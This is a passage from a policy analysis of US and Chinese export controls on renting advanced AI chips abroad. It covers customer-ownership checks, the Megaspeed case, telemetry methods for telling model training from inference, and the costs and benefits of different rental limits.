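|---|---|---|---|
| Bare servers | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dedicated endpoint for the customer's own model | Covered | Probably not | Covered |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Probably covered | Probably not | Covered |
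| Prompts to the provider's model | Possibly covered | Not covered | Probably not |

The Senate text would let a provider avoid the controls by managing the customer's servers. A Chinese company could get the same 2,000 chips as a dedicated endpoint, with the provider installing the serving software. The House text avoids this but would let a future administration restrict chatbots without returning to Congress. IAPS's wording follows the important differences most closely because it depends on whether the customer controls the model. It still needs a minimum size, since a start-up that fine-tunes a small model through an API can also "train".

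Any of the three would settle more than the November rule can, by giving BIS a clear basis for dealing with rentals in Virginia and with tenants already in place when a rule took effect. Congress would also have to decide whether to endorse BIS's view of the years since 2023.

### China's draft controls

China has proposed its own controls, which are based on the model instead of the chip. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

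The ministry's distinction makes sense if the aim is to keep valuable weights in China. Deploying a model in Malaysia puts its weights on machines abroad, where the host or an intruder might copy them. A foreigner who uses the same model through a server in Shanghai receives only its outputs. The AI Diffusion Rule similarly controlled where the weights of the most advanced American models could go, but not API access to them.

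A Chinese company that wants to serve its own restricted model from Malaysia would probably need only a Chinese licence for the model if it used 400 H100s. With 2,000, it would still need that licence, and its host would need an American one for the chips. The company could avoid both by serving foreign customers from China through an API, but that would use the domestic chips that renting abroad was meant to spare.

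## Whether a provider can tell who the customer is and what the chips are doing

A data-centre operator in Johor can comply with the November 2026 rule only if it knows which tenants are restricted customers. If the rule treated training and inference differently, the operator would also have to know what each tenant was running. Cloud companies have checked customers' identities for years, though a determined customer can mislead them. Methods for working out what rented chips are doing without reading the customer's files are newer, and the best experiments date from 2026.

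### Checking the customer and its owners

Know-your-customer checks come from banks, which must establish who is opening an account and who ultimately owns the business. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2023 that companies renting out computing power do the same for their largest customers. The government would set a threshold and revise it over time, and providers would verify customers above it and report high-risk ones. One advantage over controlling chip sales is that a provider can cut off a tenant at any time, but a seller cannot recall a chip.

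Providers already hold much of the information needed to identify their customers. Heim and colleagues list legal names, identity documents, bank details, tax numbers, and the locations and devices from which people log in, but customers can falsify much of this. Because few customers rent enough chips to train a leading model, the paper suggests borrowing "enhanced due diligence", the extra checks that banks make on risky clients. These can include commissioning an intelligence report on a client's owners.

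A customer's ownership is usually harder to establish than its identity. The Chinese company that trained a model in Malaysia rented through a Kuala Lumpur company with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. A provider that looked up the tenant would find a real local company. To trace it to Beijing, the provider would need the parent's shareholder records, and it might have to rely on the customer to supply them.

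American sellers faced this problem in September 2025, when BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) concluded that sellers had to trace each foreign buyer to its ultimate owners to comply. A seller that could not determine who owned a buyer had to apply for a licence. A large minority stake was also a warning sign, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year that November.

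The November 2026 rule uses a different test, based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. However, National Law Review reports that BIS expects records on whether restricted-country persons directly or indirectly own or control a data centre's customers. Jones Day describes the rule as also covering companies owned by individuals in those countries. A Singapore start-up whose founder lives in Shanghai might therefore need no licence under the headquarters test but still have to explain its ownership to the data centre operator.

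### The chip seller's duty to ask

Several companies can stand between a chip's manufacturer and its user. A server maker may sell to a cloud company, which puts the machines in a landlord's building and rents them to a reseller, whose client is in Beijing. Each company usually knows only those it deals with directly.

BIS has tried to overcome this by making the seller responsible for finding out about the tenants. Before shipping without a licence, the seller must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks. National Law Review calls this knowing "thy customer's customer". If a reseller is involved, the seller has to learn about a company one step further away, and depends entirely on what the data centre and the reseller have collected.

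The duty gives the seller a strong reason to ask, since a missing answer can block a sale. It is less useful against a false answer, which a tenant can give and the operator can pass to the seller in good faith. It also applies at the time of shipment, while servers stay in use for years and tenants change. BIS makes the operator responsible for later changes, but the operator gets its revenue from the tenants it is supposed to report.

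### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, has become the main example of how hard it is to know a customer. It started in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023. Bloomberg described it as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia.

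Megaspeed's accounts were unusual. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million, according to Head Topics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations*, which draws on business filings. Its cash-flow statement recorded only $844,555 of investment spending in 2024, so it presumably acquired most of the assets on credit or with another company's money.

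The US Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* takes its timeline from a statement the Commerce and Justice departments issued on 16 November 2026. Investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. That month BIS officials and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its then chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, but neither department has disclosed any charges.

 

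Business filings list Huang as managing director only until November 2023, but she was still speaking for the company as chief executive in June 2025. The company says she left in August 2025. A provider or seller that checked only those filings would have missed the person US officials treated as the company's head.

Two allegations about Megaspeed are often confused. One is that it sent chips on to China, which would be smuggling. The other is that the chips stayed in Southeast Asia and Chinese companies rented them, which most lawyers considered legal before November 2026. The New York Times raised both possibilities in October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, and Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

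The main published reason to suspect smuggling is that, according to a December 2025 Tom's Hardware report, US officials had noticed Megaspeed importing more chips than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold. As a rough check, $4.6 billion would buy about 106,000 B200s at the price Indosat paid in Indonesia, and those chips would need about 220 megawatts. The one large Malaysian lease that ChinaTalk described was for 68.4 megawatts. But Megaspeed operates in several countries and has not disclosed how many chips it has, so this doesn't establish that any are missing.

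On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS did not say diversion had occurred.

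| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed's affiliates imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware | Reported from trade and company records |
| Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025 | Confirmed by the US government |
| Alibaba owned a firm with a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary | Reported with the Entity List decision |
| Chips went from Southeast Asia to China | Alleged; investigations continue |
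| Megaspeed broke US export rules | Alleged; Megaspeed denies it |
| Alice Huang spied for China | Suspected by US authorities; China calls the claim groundless |

Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left his country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Singapore's prime minister said the police had investigated Huang and released her because they had no basis to prosecute, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*.

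C4ADS (2026), a research group, used public records to map the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer under US scrutiny, apparently Megaspeed. The case suggests that a provider or seller should ask who owns a customer and also compare its orders with its finances and the space it has for the chips.

### What a provider sees without reading customer data

Even a company that rents out bare servers knows a lot about how customers use them. The table combines the indicators Heim and colleagues describe with how training and inference work.

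| Reading | Large training run | Serving many users |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and hours billed | Thousands of linked chips for weeks | Any number, often in separate groups |
| Chip activity | High and fairly constant | Rises and falls with demand |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy and regular | Mostly within each copy of the model |
| Traffic with the internet | Little during the run | A steady stream of prompts and answers |
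| Storage | Training data read in, model saved regularly | Weights loaded when a copy starts |
| Power | High, with a pattern that repeats at each step | Usually lower and less regular |

Bills are the most reliable of these, since a customer can't easily hide how many chips it rents. The provider can also use them to calculate the most computation the customer could have done. Two thousand H100s running at peak speed for 90 days perform at most 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a provider can rule out a 10^26 FLOP run on those chips without examining the job. Heim and colleagues call this estimate compute accounting.

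The other readings can mislead. Customers can change their programs to alter power use or network traffic, though this usually slows the programs down. Number format is also a poor guide to whether chips are training a model or running inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers, though many people assume training needs more digits than inference. The paper suggests checking whether weights in memory change, which it estimates could be feasible within three years.

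### How accurately the readings separate training from inference

When Heim and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2024, the best-known result came from a study that classified AI jobs with 95 percent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs on a university computer system. They doubted the result would hold in commercial data centres, because researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought a 5 percent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

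Two experiments in 2026 tested the distinction directly. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 1,404 jobs on nine chip models. They trained a classifier to recognise training from nine basic readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second.

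| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once | One H200 |
| Length of each sample | 30 seconds | Five seconds |
| Accuracy on ordinary jobs | 98.2% | 97% |
| Detection of disguised training by a method new to the detector | 95.2% on average; 43 to 87% in the hardest cases | At least 99% for three methods; 48 to 88% for a fourth |

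Training stands out mainly because the chips calculate corrections and then update the model's weights, which they don't do during inference. During the update, a chip draws less power because it is waiting for memory. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looked for this brief dip, which raised detection of the hardest disguise to at least 98 percent. Disguising the training also slowed it by 28 to 69 percent, so a customer with 757 H100s would get no more training done than an honest one with between 232 and 544.

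In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest cases, the evader had studied how the detector worked. Their detector caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised jobs that used several chips together, which is encouraging because large training runs need many chips. But they tested at most eight chips, and nobody has shown that the result holds for thousands.

When training is rare, even a small error rate can make most alarms false. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 jobs were training, the detector would flag 99 of them and about 303 other jobs, so about three in four alarms would be false. Watching a job for days would remove random errors, but not mistakes the detector makes consistently about one kind of job. A provider could make each alarm more credible by checking only its largest rentals, where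 training is more common.

A provider can also ask customers to declare what they are running and then check the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares two ways to check it using a chip's supply current. One method learns from labelled examples of training, as the other detectors do. The other learns only what the declared work looks like and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of training or of attempts to disguise it.

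None of these methods settles what should count as training, so an accurate detector will label the generation stage of reinforcement learning as inference.

### Privacy, encryption and bare servers

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data without permission, except to keep their systems working or when the law requires it. Monitoring basic readings such as temperature and power avoids most of the conflict with that promise. Earlier methods that used more detailed counters were less practical. Rahman and Tajdari report that one of them slowed the chips' work by 13 to 54 times.

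More detailed physical measurements can expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that recovered a model's design or weights from physical signals, and other work that reconstructed users' text from the pattern of "experts" a model used. Their detector lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, so a regulator could collect less data than they did.

Encryption limits what the provider can learn through software. Nvidia's H100 can create a trusted execution environment, a protected area that hides the customer's code and data from the machine's owner. The provider would still know how many chips it had rented out and for how long, and how much power they used. The same technology could let a customer prove a fact about its job, such as how much computing it used, without revealing anything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025)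 describes meters built into chips that could support such proofs.

Bare servers are harder to monitor. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the underlying operating system, so the provider can trust the readings. A customer that rents a bare server installs the operating system itself and could report false readings. The provider can then rely only on its billing records, its network equipment and the power supply to each rack. Sensors like Gargiulo and Kulp's would not depend on the customer's software, but someone would have to install and guard them inside the data centre.

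### Which lines a provider can enforce

| Basis of the rule | What someone has to establish | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Whether a job is training | Chip readings, power and network traffic | Mixed or disguised jobs; little view into bare servers |
| Capacity | How many chips a customer can use | The provider's inventory and bills | A customer can split its rentals among providers |
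| Ownership | Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | Company registers, accounts and the customer's documents | Front companies and false documents |
| Facility share | What proportion of a site restricted customers use | Inventory, plus the ownership of every large tenant | The answer changes when other tenants come or go |

Capacity is the easiest thing to measure, but the November 2026 limit applies only to restricted customers, so a provider that counts its chips perfectly can still apply the limit to the wrong customers if it is mistaken about who owns them. The facility-share test has the same weakness and also requires the operator to know about all its tenants.

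A capacity limit helps with the ownership problem by reducing the number of customers worth investigating closely. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental just above the limit costs about $13 million a year. A provider can ask for audited accounts and shareholder records before signing a contract of that size, but it could not do so for every customer with a credit card. If BIS adds together the capacity of all restricted customers at a site, however, the provider will also have to check small ones.

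No single provider can tell whether a customer has rented more chips elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises assuming that apparently unrelated cloud customers may be working together. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report in a common format so that regulators can add up a customer's rentals across providers, and that they record the customer's computing speed as well as its total compute. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that authorities could detect training runs split across hosts if each host could classify the jobs on its own chips. Workload detection is therefore most useful as a check on large or suspicious rentals, even under a rule that counts capacity.

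### BIS and the governments where the chips are

BIS can question an American chip seller directly, but it needs local help to inspect a data centre abroad. Its officials visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police. Singapore has said it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its prime minister said Singapore's own investigation concerns possible breaches of Singaporean law. In a separate case involving 917 servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, Singaporean prosecutors have brought 41 charges against a director of one of the companies that bought them.

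Malaysia has required a permit since July 2025 to export, re-export or tranship advanced American AI chips. According to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed*, Megaspeed's subsidiary does not need a permit to import chips, and the ministry has never given it one to export them. The ministry is working with customs to find out whether any left the country. That helps BIS with smuggling, but the permit is not required to rent out chips that stay in Malaysia.

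BIS's strongest leverage over a foreign operator is the operator's need for more American hardware. An operator on the Entity List has trouble buying new chips or even spare parts, but its installed servers keep running, so the threat of listing works best on a company that plans to expand.

The government also has to be willing to use the list. Before Megaspeed, BIS had added nobody to it since October 2025, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. The article cites earlier Reuters reporting that the Trump administration had held off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to avoid worsening relations with China. Megaspeed was added 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and Senator Pete Ricketts publicly asked why it took so long.

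Fortune (2026) counted nearly $420 million in BIS penalties and forfeitures over illegal shipments of chip technology to China in the year to May 2026, 60 percent of it from Applied Materials. In November, the Commerce and Justice departments said prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*.

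Those cases involve goods that crossed a border, which leave invoices, customs forms and serial numbers. A rental leaves a contract, bills and login records, mostly held by an operator abroad. An investigator trying to prove that a Kuala Lumpur tenant was working for a Beijing company would need those records, and the operator would have good reason to withhold them if they showed that it knew this.

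## The costs of a line that is too broad or too narrow

A licence requirement for remote access that is too broad stops harmless uses, such as a Shanghai hospital's rented system for transcribing doctors' notes. It also costs money, and the costs appear within days because lenders and chip sellers react to news. If the requirement is too narrow, restricted customers can keep renting the computing power that the chip controls are meant to deny them. Chinese companies then reach a given level of computing power sooner, though researchers can only estimate how much sooner.

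### One group of customers under five limits

Suppose that 1,000 restricted customers rent a total of 710,000 H100s outside China. These numbers are invented for illustration, though the total is close to the 670,000 that press reports suggest.

| Group (illustrative) | Customers | H100s each | H100s in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms running or fine-tuning downloaded models | 900 | 50 | 45,000 |
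| Mid-sized firms answering users' queries | 80 | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| Small laboratories training models | 15 | 3,000 | 45,000 |
| Large internet companies doing both | 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

Suppose also that the government wants to stop the laboratories and the internet companies, which together rent 545,000 chips, and has no objection to the other 980 customers. It refuses every licence application, and each refused customer keeps renting up to the limit.

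| Limit per customer | Customers over the limit | Chips lost by the 980 harmless customers | Chips lost by the 20 targeted customers | Time for a rental at the limit to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chips at all | 1,000 | 165,000 | 545,000 | not possible |
| 750 H100s (about BIS's limit) | 100 | 60,000 | 530,000 | 155 days |
| 2,000 H100s | 20 | none | 505,000 | 58 days |
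| 5,000 H100s | 5 | none | 475,000 | 23 days |
| 50,000 H100s | 5 | none | 250,000 | 2 days |

As the limit rises, the harm from a line that is too broad and the harm from one that is too narrow change at very different rates. Raising the limit from zero to 750 chips spares 900 small firms and lets the targeted companies keep only 15,000 chips. Raising it to 2,000 also spares the mid-sized firms and lets the targeted companies keep another 25,000. Judged by the number of chips, 2,000 is a better limit than BIS's.

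But with 2,000 chips, each of the 20 targeted companies could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in two months instead of five. A government can accept that if it worries about China's total computing power, but might not if it worries about how many laboratories can build a capable model.

These results depend on a few companies renting most of the chips. If the five internet companies rented 10,000 chips each, a limit of 5,000 would take away only half their capacity. Real rentals seem concentrated, at least by location. ChinaTalk reports that three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas computing power that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But Epoch AI's tracking may miss small sites, and one site can have many tenants.

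Of the limits in the table, only a complete ban would affect a hacking group that rents eight chips. It would also take 165,000 chips from the harmless customers, a large loss to stop a group that could probably rent eight chips through a front company.

### What the November rule has cost so far

BIS reviews applications case by case, so some of the 60,000 harmless chips in the illustration would get licences, but the customers would face delays. The ChinaTalk article says BIS expects only about 100 more licence applications a year, but adds that the agency has become much slower at processing them.

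Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), which relays reporting by the Financial Times and Bloomberg, quotes a cloud executive who said no one knew how to apply while the 90-day deadline approached. At the late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for each B300, an operator with 1,000 of them idle would lose about $15.5 million in revenue over 90 days.

Checking customers costs money even where no licence is needed and every tenant is a local bank. Holland & Knight expects a "significant new compliance burden" across the whole supply chain, and the Remote Access Security Act would add to it. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026), a lawyer at Crowell tells cloud companies to expect closer checks on foreign users and to document individual transactions.

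The market reacted faster than BIS could process any application. Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, customers and suppliers had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business by early December. Some of that business may come back, since the total includes delays.

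Lenders also held back. Freedom Bunker lists four loans:

| Borrower | Loan | Expected tenants | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance and others | Under review |
| Aolani Cloud, Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | On hold |
| Digital Halo, Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba and others | One bank declined |
| GMI Cloud, Thailand | $300 million | Tencent | At least one private fund declined |

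All four projects planned to serve large Chinese companies, so for a government that wants to cut those companies off, most of this loss is intended. The harm from an overly broad line falls on others, such as Bridge's other customers or a Thai university whose server order Dell can no longer deliver. That harm comes mainly from the separate licence requirement for five countries and from Nvidia's caution, so raising the 12,000,000 TPP limit would do little to reduce it.

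Operators have at least been able to look for other tenants. Ronit Jain, who runs the computing exchange Liquid Compute, said in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* that Asian providers were trying to sell spare capacity in the United States. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* cites a CNBC report that sellers were offering thousands of B300s.

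B300 rents fell 7 percent between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. Jain said prices were already dropping in October, so the rule may not explain the whole fall. Rents were still 58 percent higher than a year earlier. If demand stays that strong, much of what Asian landlords lose will become cheaper computing for American customers, and the total loss will be smaller than the value of the cancelled contracts.

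Operators that cannot easily sell to Americans have a harder time finding new tenants. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a Tom's Hardware article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. A Singapore company told the Financial Times that it had difficulty finding enough non-Chinese clients outside the United States. An operator that cannot reach 51 percent would have to rent less to Chinese customers, even harmless ones.

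American cloud companies have lost business too. In early November, after US officials raised concerns, Oracle pulled out of a deal to rent 100,000 chips to Tencent, reportedly for five years, according to ChinaTalk. Even at $2 per chip-hour, that lease would have been worth about $8.8 billion.

### Relations with the countries that host the chips

BIS named five high-risk countries. It also wrote that it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in its export-control system. A country could therefore face penalties on unrelated exports because of what its data centres rent out.

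Companies with American headquarters are exempt from the country licence, which adds to the friction because it gives them a commercial advantage in a market that local firms helped to build. Asia-Pacific lenders had expanded data-centre loans from almost nothing to $49 billion within several years, according to Bloomberg data cited by Freedom Bunker.

Malaysia has so far responded by collecting more information. Its trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those records could help investigators look for missing chips, but they would not show who uses the chips remotely.

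The November rule does avoid the error that drew the loudest complaints in 2025, when chipmakers, cloud companies and trade associations attacked the AI Diffusion Rule for imposing licensing worldwide. The Standard's *Tech industry slams Biden's new AI chip rules* reports their warning that the rule could severely damage American competitiveness. BIS now focuses its limit on restricted customers, so an Indian or Brazilian company can rent any amount of computing power for its own use, though a Brazilian data centre still needs a licence to import the chips.

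Controls that leave out data centres in the United States are both too broad and too narrow. If Tencent moved a rental from Johor to Virginia, the Malaysian operator would lose the business and Tencent would keep the computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can also legally build their own data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

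### What Chinese companies gain from rented chips

Rented chips are a large part of China's AI computing supply. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals provide the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s, or about a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That would put China's total at around 6 million H100s, but ChinaTalk separately estimated it at 2.8 million. If the smaller figure is right, rentals supply more than two fifths of the total.

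Rented chips also seem to matter for the best models. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories, and those laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips. Without a limit, the rented supply was growing fast. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

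The benefit of stopping these rentals is that Chinese companies would take longer to reach a given amount of computing power. In ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented capacity that the rule stops adds a bit more than a month to the delay at the end of 2028. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop somewhat over half of the rentals. The delay in model quality is probably shorter than the delay in computing power, because Chinese laboratories can copy methods and distil American models.

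Chip leakage could shorten the delay further. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If that figure includes servers and cooling, it corresponds to 1.1 to 1.6 million H100s, about as much as the rentals.

Their published evidence is a gap in trade statistics. China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records as exports to China, because China counts goods that pass through other countries. Some of these are ordinary servers that no rule restricts, but the authors infer that many contain AI chips because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. This is persuasive evidence that some chips are getting through, but the 1.5-gigawatt estimate also depends on private data.

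Smuggled chips and rented ones can substitute for each other, so closing only one route makes the other more profitable. Tom's Hardware reported that in October a B300 server that sold for about $600,000 elsewhere fetched $2.8 million in China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* treats closing both routes as necessary for any coherent policy, strict or lenient.

Chinese companies also try to rent chips before a rule comes out. Reuters, citing three unnamed people, reported on 12 November that they were rushing to reserve capacity abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). BIS published its rule four days later. The rule also requires licences for existing large rentals, so early reservations may not help these companies much.

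### Replacing rented chips with Huawei's

A control is less useful if the customer has a good substitute. Someone who loses access to a hosted American model can switch to a Chinese one within minutes. A company that loses thousands of rented Nvidia chips has to find other hardware, and how well that works depends on what it wants to do.

Inference moves fairly easily to other chips. By DeepSeek's December figures, its service on Huawei's Ascend chips gives each user 138 tokens a second, 58 percent of the speed on chips that are probably Nvidia's. That is still usable, since people read far more slowly. These figures measure speed per user, so they don't show how many Huawei chips it takes to replace one Nvidia chip.

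Chinese firms can also use weaker Nvidia products that the United States allows. They have bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards this year, mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill, and have ordered more than 6 million of the newer RTX Pro 5500.

**Training is harder to move.** Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger site has 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, which is one measure of how far behind China's large sites are. But 7 percent is still a lot of computing power. Horinger would have 70,000 H100-equivalents for every million in Colossus 2. If those 70,000 worked together as efficiently as H100s do, which is a generous assumption, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than a year.

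Horinger could therefore train a good model but could not keep up with the largest American runs. DePue's evidence and the price of smuggled B300s both suggest that Chinese laboratories much prefer Nvidia's chips for their most advanced work. *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says Chinese developers still tell him the same.

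The number of chips is as much of a problem as their quality. According to Tom's Hardware, China's total supply this year will be up to 3.5 million AI chips, against demand for well over 5 million. Huawei accounts for 1.6 million of that supply. A Huawei chip that answers users' questions cannot train a model at the same time, so moving inference to domestic chips takes capacity from training. Supply could more than double next year, and Triolo thinks Chinese chipmakers may start to catch up with demand in 2027.

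SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train at home and run inference overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI, although hardware considerations alone would favour the reverse. The BIS rule may explain why. Training needs a large linked cluster, which exceeds the rule's limit and is easy to notice, while a company can divide inference among unrelated sites that each stay below the limit.

Moonshot is already looking for inference capacity in Europe. It has discussed clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, at least 24 times the limit, so it would need licences, many smaller rentals or a more permissive rule.

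### What an exemption for inference would give back

An exemption for inference would also help a company train models, because chips can do both. If DeepSeek's speed figures are a fair guide to how much work each chip does, a company serving its users on 1,730 Huawei chips in China could use the exemption to move that service to 1,000 rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, then use the Huawei chips for training.

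How much training capacity that adds depends on how well Huawei's chips train models. If each does a third as much useful training as an Nvidia chip, exempting inference gives the company the equivalent of about 580 Nvidia chips, more than half of what a direct training rental of the same size would supply. If each does two thirds as much, the company gains the equivalent of about 1,150, which is more than the direct rental would supply. An exemption would be safe only if Huawei's chips were useful for inference but nearly useless for training, and Horinger suggests that this is not so.

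The effect would be greatest for companies that already own many domestic chips, which is a reason to cap any exemption. A start-up with none has nothing to free up, so renting 1,500 chips to run its chatbot would not help it train. In the illustration, BIS could keep its general limit of 750 H100s but allow up to 2,000 where the provider runs the serving software and can see that the chips are answering users. The 80 mid-sized firms would regain access to their 60,000 chips. The 20 targeted companies could each rent another 1,250, or 25,000 in all, about 5 percent of what they would otherwise lose.

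An exemption with no cap would weaken the controls far more. If the five internet companies used half of their chips for inference, the exemption would return almost 250,000 chips to them, and the host would also have to trust their account of how they used the other half.

### The case each side makes

Those who want tighter control emphasise timing. Rhodium Group describes an argument, made by Anthropic and others, that AI may soon automate much of the work of building better AI, known as recursive self-improvement. If so, whoever leads at that point could gain a lasting advantage, and a delay of a few months could matter a great deal. Supporters of tighter control also argue that the United States can reasonably slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too.

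This is a serious argument for a low limit, though it depends on an uncertain prediction about how quickly automated research will speed up progress. Anthropic also gains commercially if its Chinese competitors have less computing power.

Chip and cloud companies emphasise lost sales and the growth of Chinese rivals. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips. Haishi Li, an economist quoted by Pak, partly agrees. Li expects the November rule to slow Chinese AI firms but calls it great news for Chinese chipmakers, which now have the home market to themselves.

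There is evidence for Li's view of the home market. Nvidia said by 20 November that it had stopped sending H200s to China after limited shipments, according to Kasanmascheff's *Nvidia B300 Chip Exporters Have to Find New Buyers*. But Beijing was already promoting domestic chips, so it is hard to know how much additional effect the American controls have. The industry also worries about American innovation. In *AI Export Controls*, the American Action Forum expects the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill to limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries.

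Those who want foreign users to depend on American services would let Chinese companies rent chips, preferably from American cloud companies. Their argument is stronger for rentals than for sales, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while a sold chip stays with its buyer. A government could threaten to end access during negotiations. This works only if Washington is willing to carry out the threat, and only while Chinese companies have no replacement for the rented chips. Chinese companies would keep the weights of any models they had already trained, even after losing access.

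Rhodium tested a lenient policy of this kind against strict enforcement and estimated how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030:

| Policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls on rentals, smuggling and H200 sales | 17 times | 5 times |

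Strict controls produce the larger lead in both columns. Advocates of keeping China dependent would object that the policy itself determines which column applies. If they are completely right, renting to China keeps its chip industry weak and strict controls make it strong. The American lead in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, and the lenient policy earns more revenue.

Even in that case, Rhodium expects strict controls to give a larger lead sooner, raising it from 6 to 12 times in 2027, compared with a peak of 7 times under the lenient policy. The choice depends on whether a larger lead in 2027 is worth more than the revenue and leverage of the following years. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a compromise that commits fully to neither policy.

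Wessner (2026) takes a position between these camps in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but cannot by themselves secure a lasting American lead. He therefore recommends that the government combine targeted restrictions with sustained investment in innovation.

### Which disagreements are about facts

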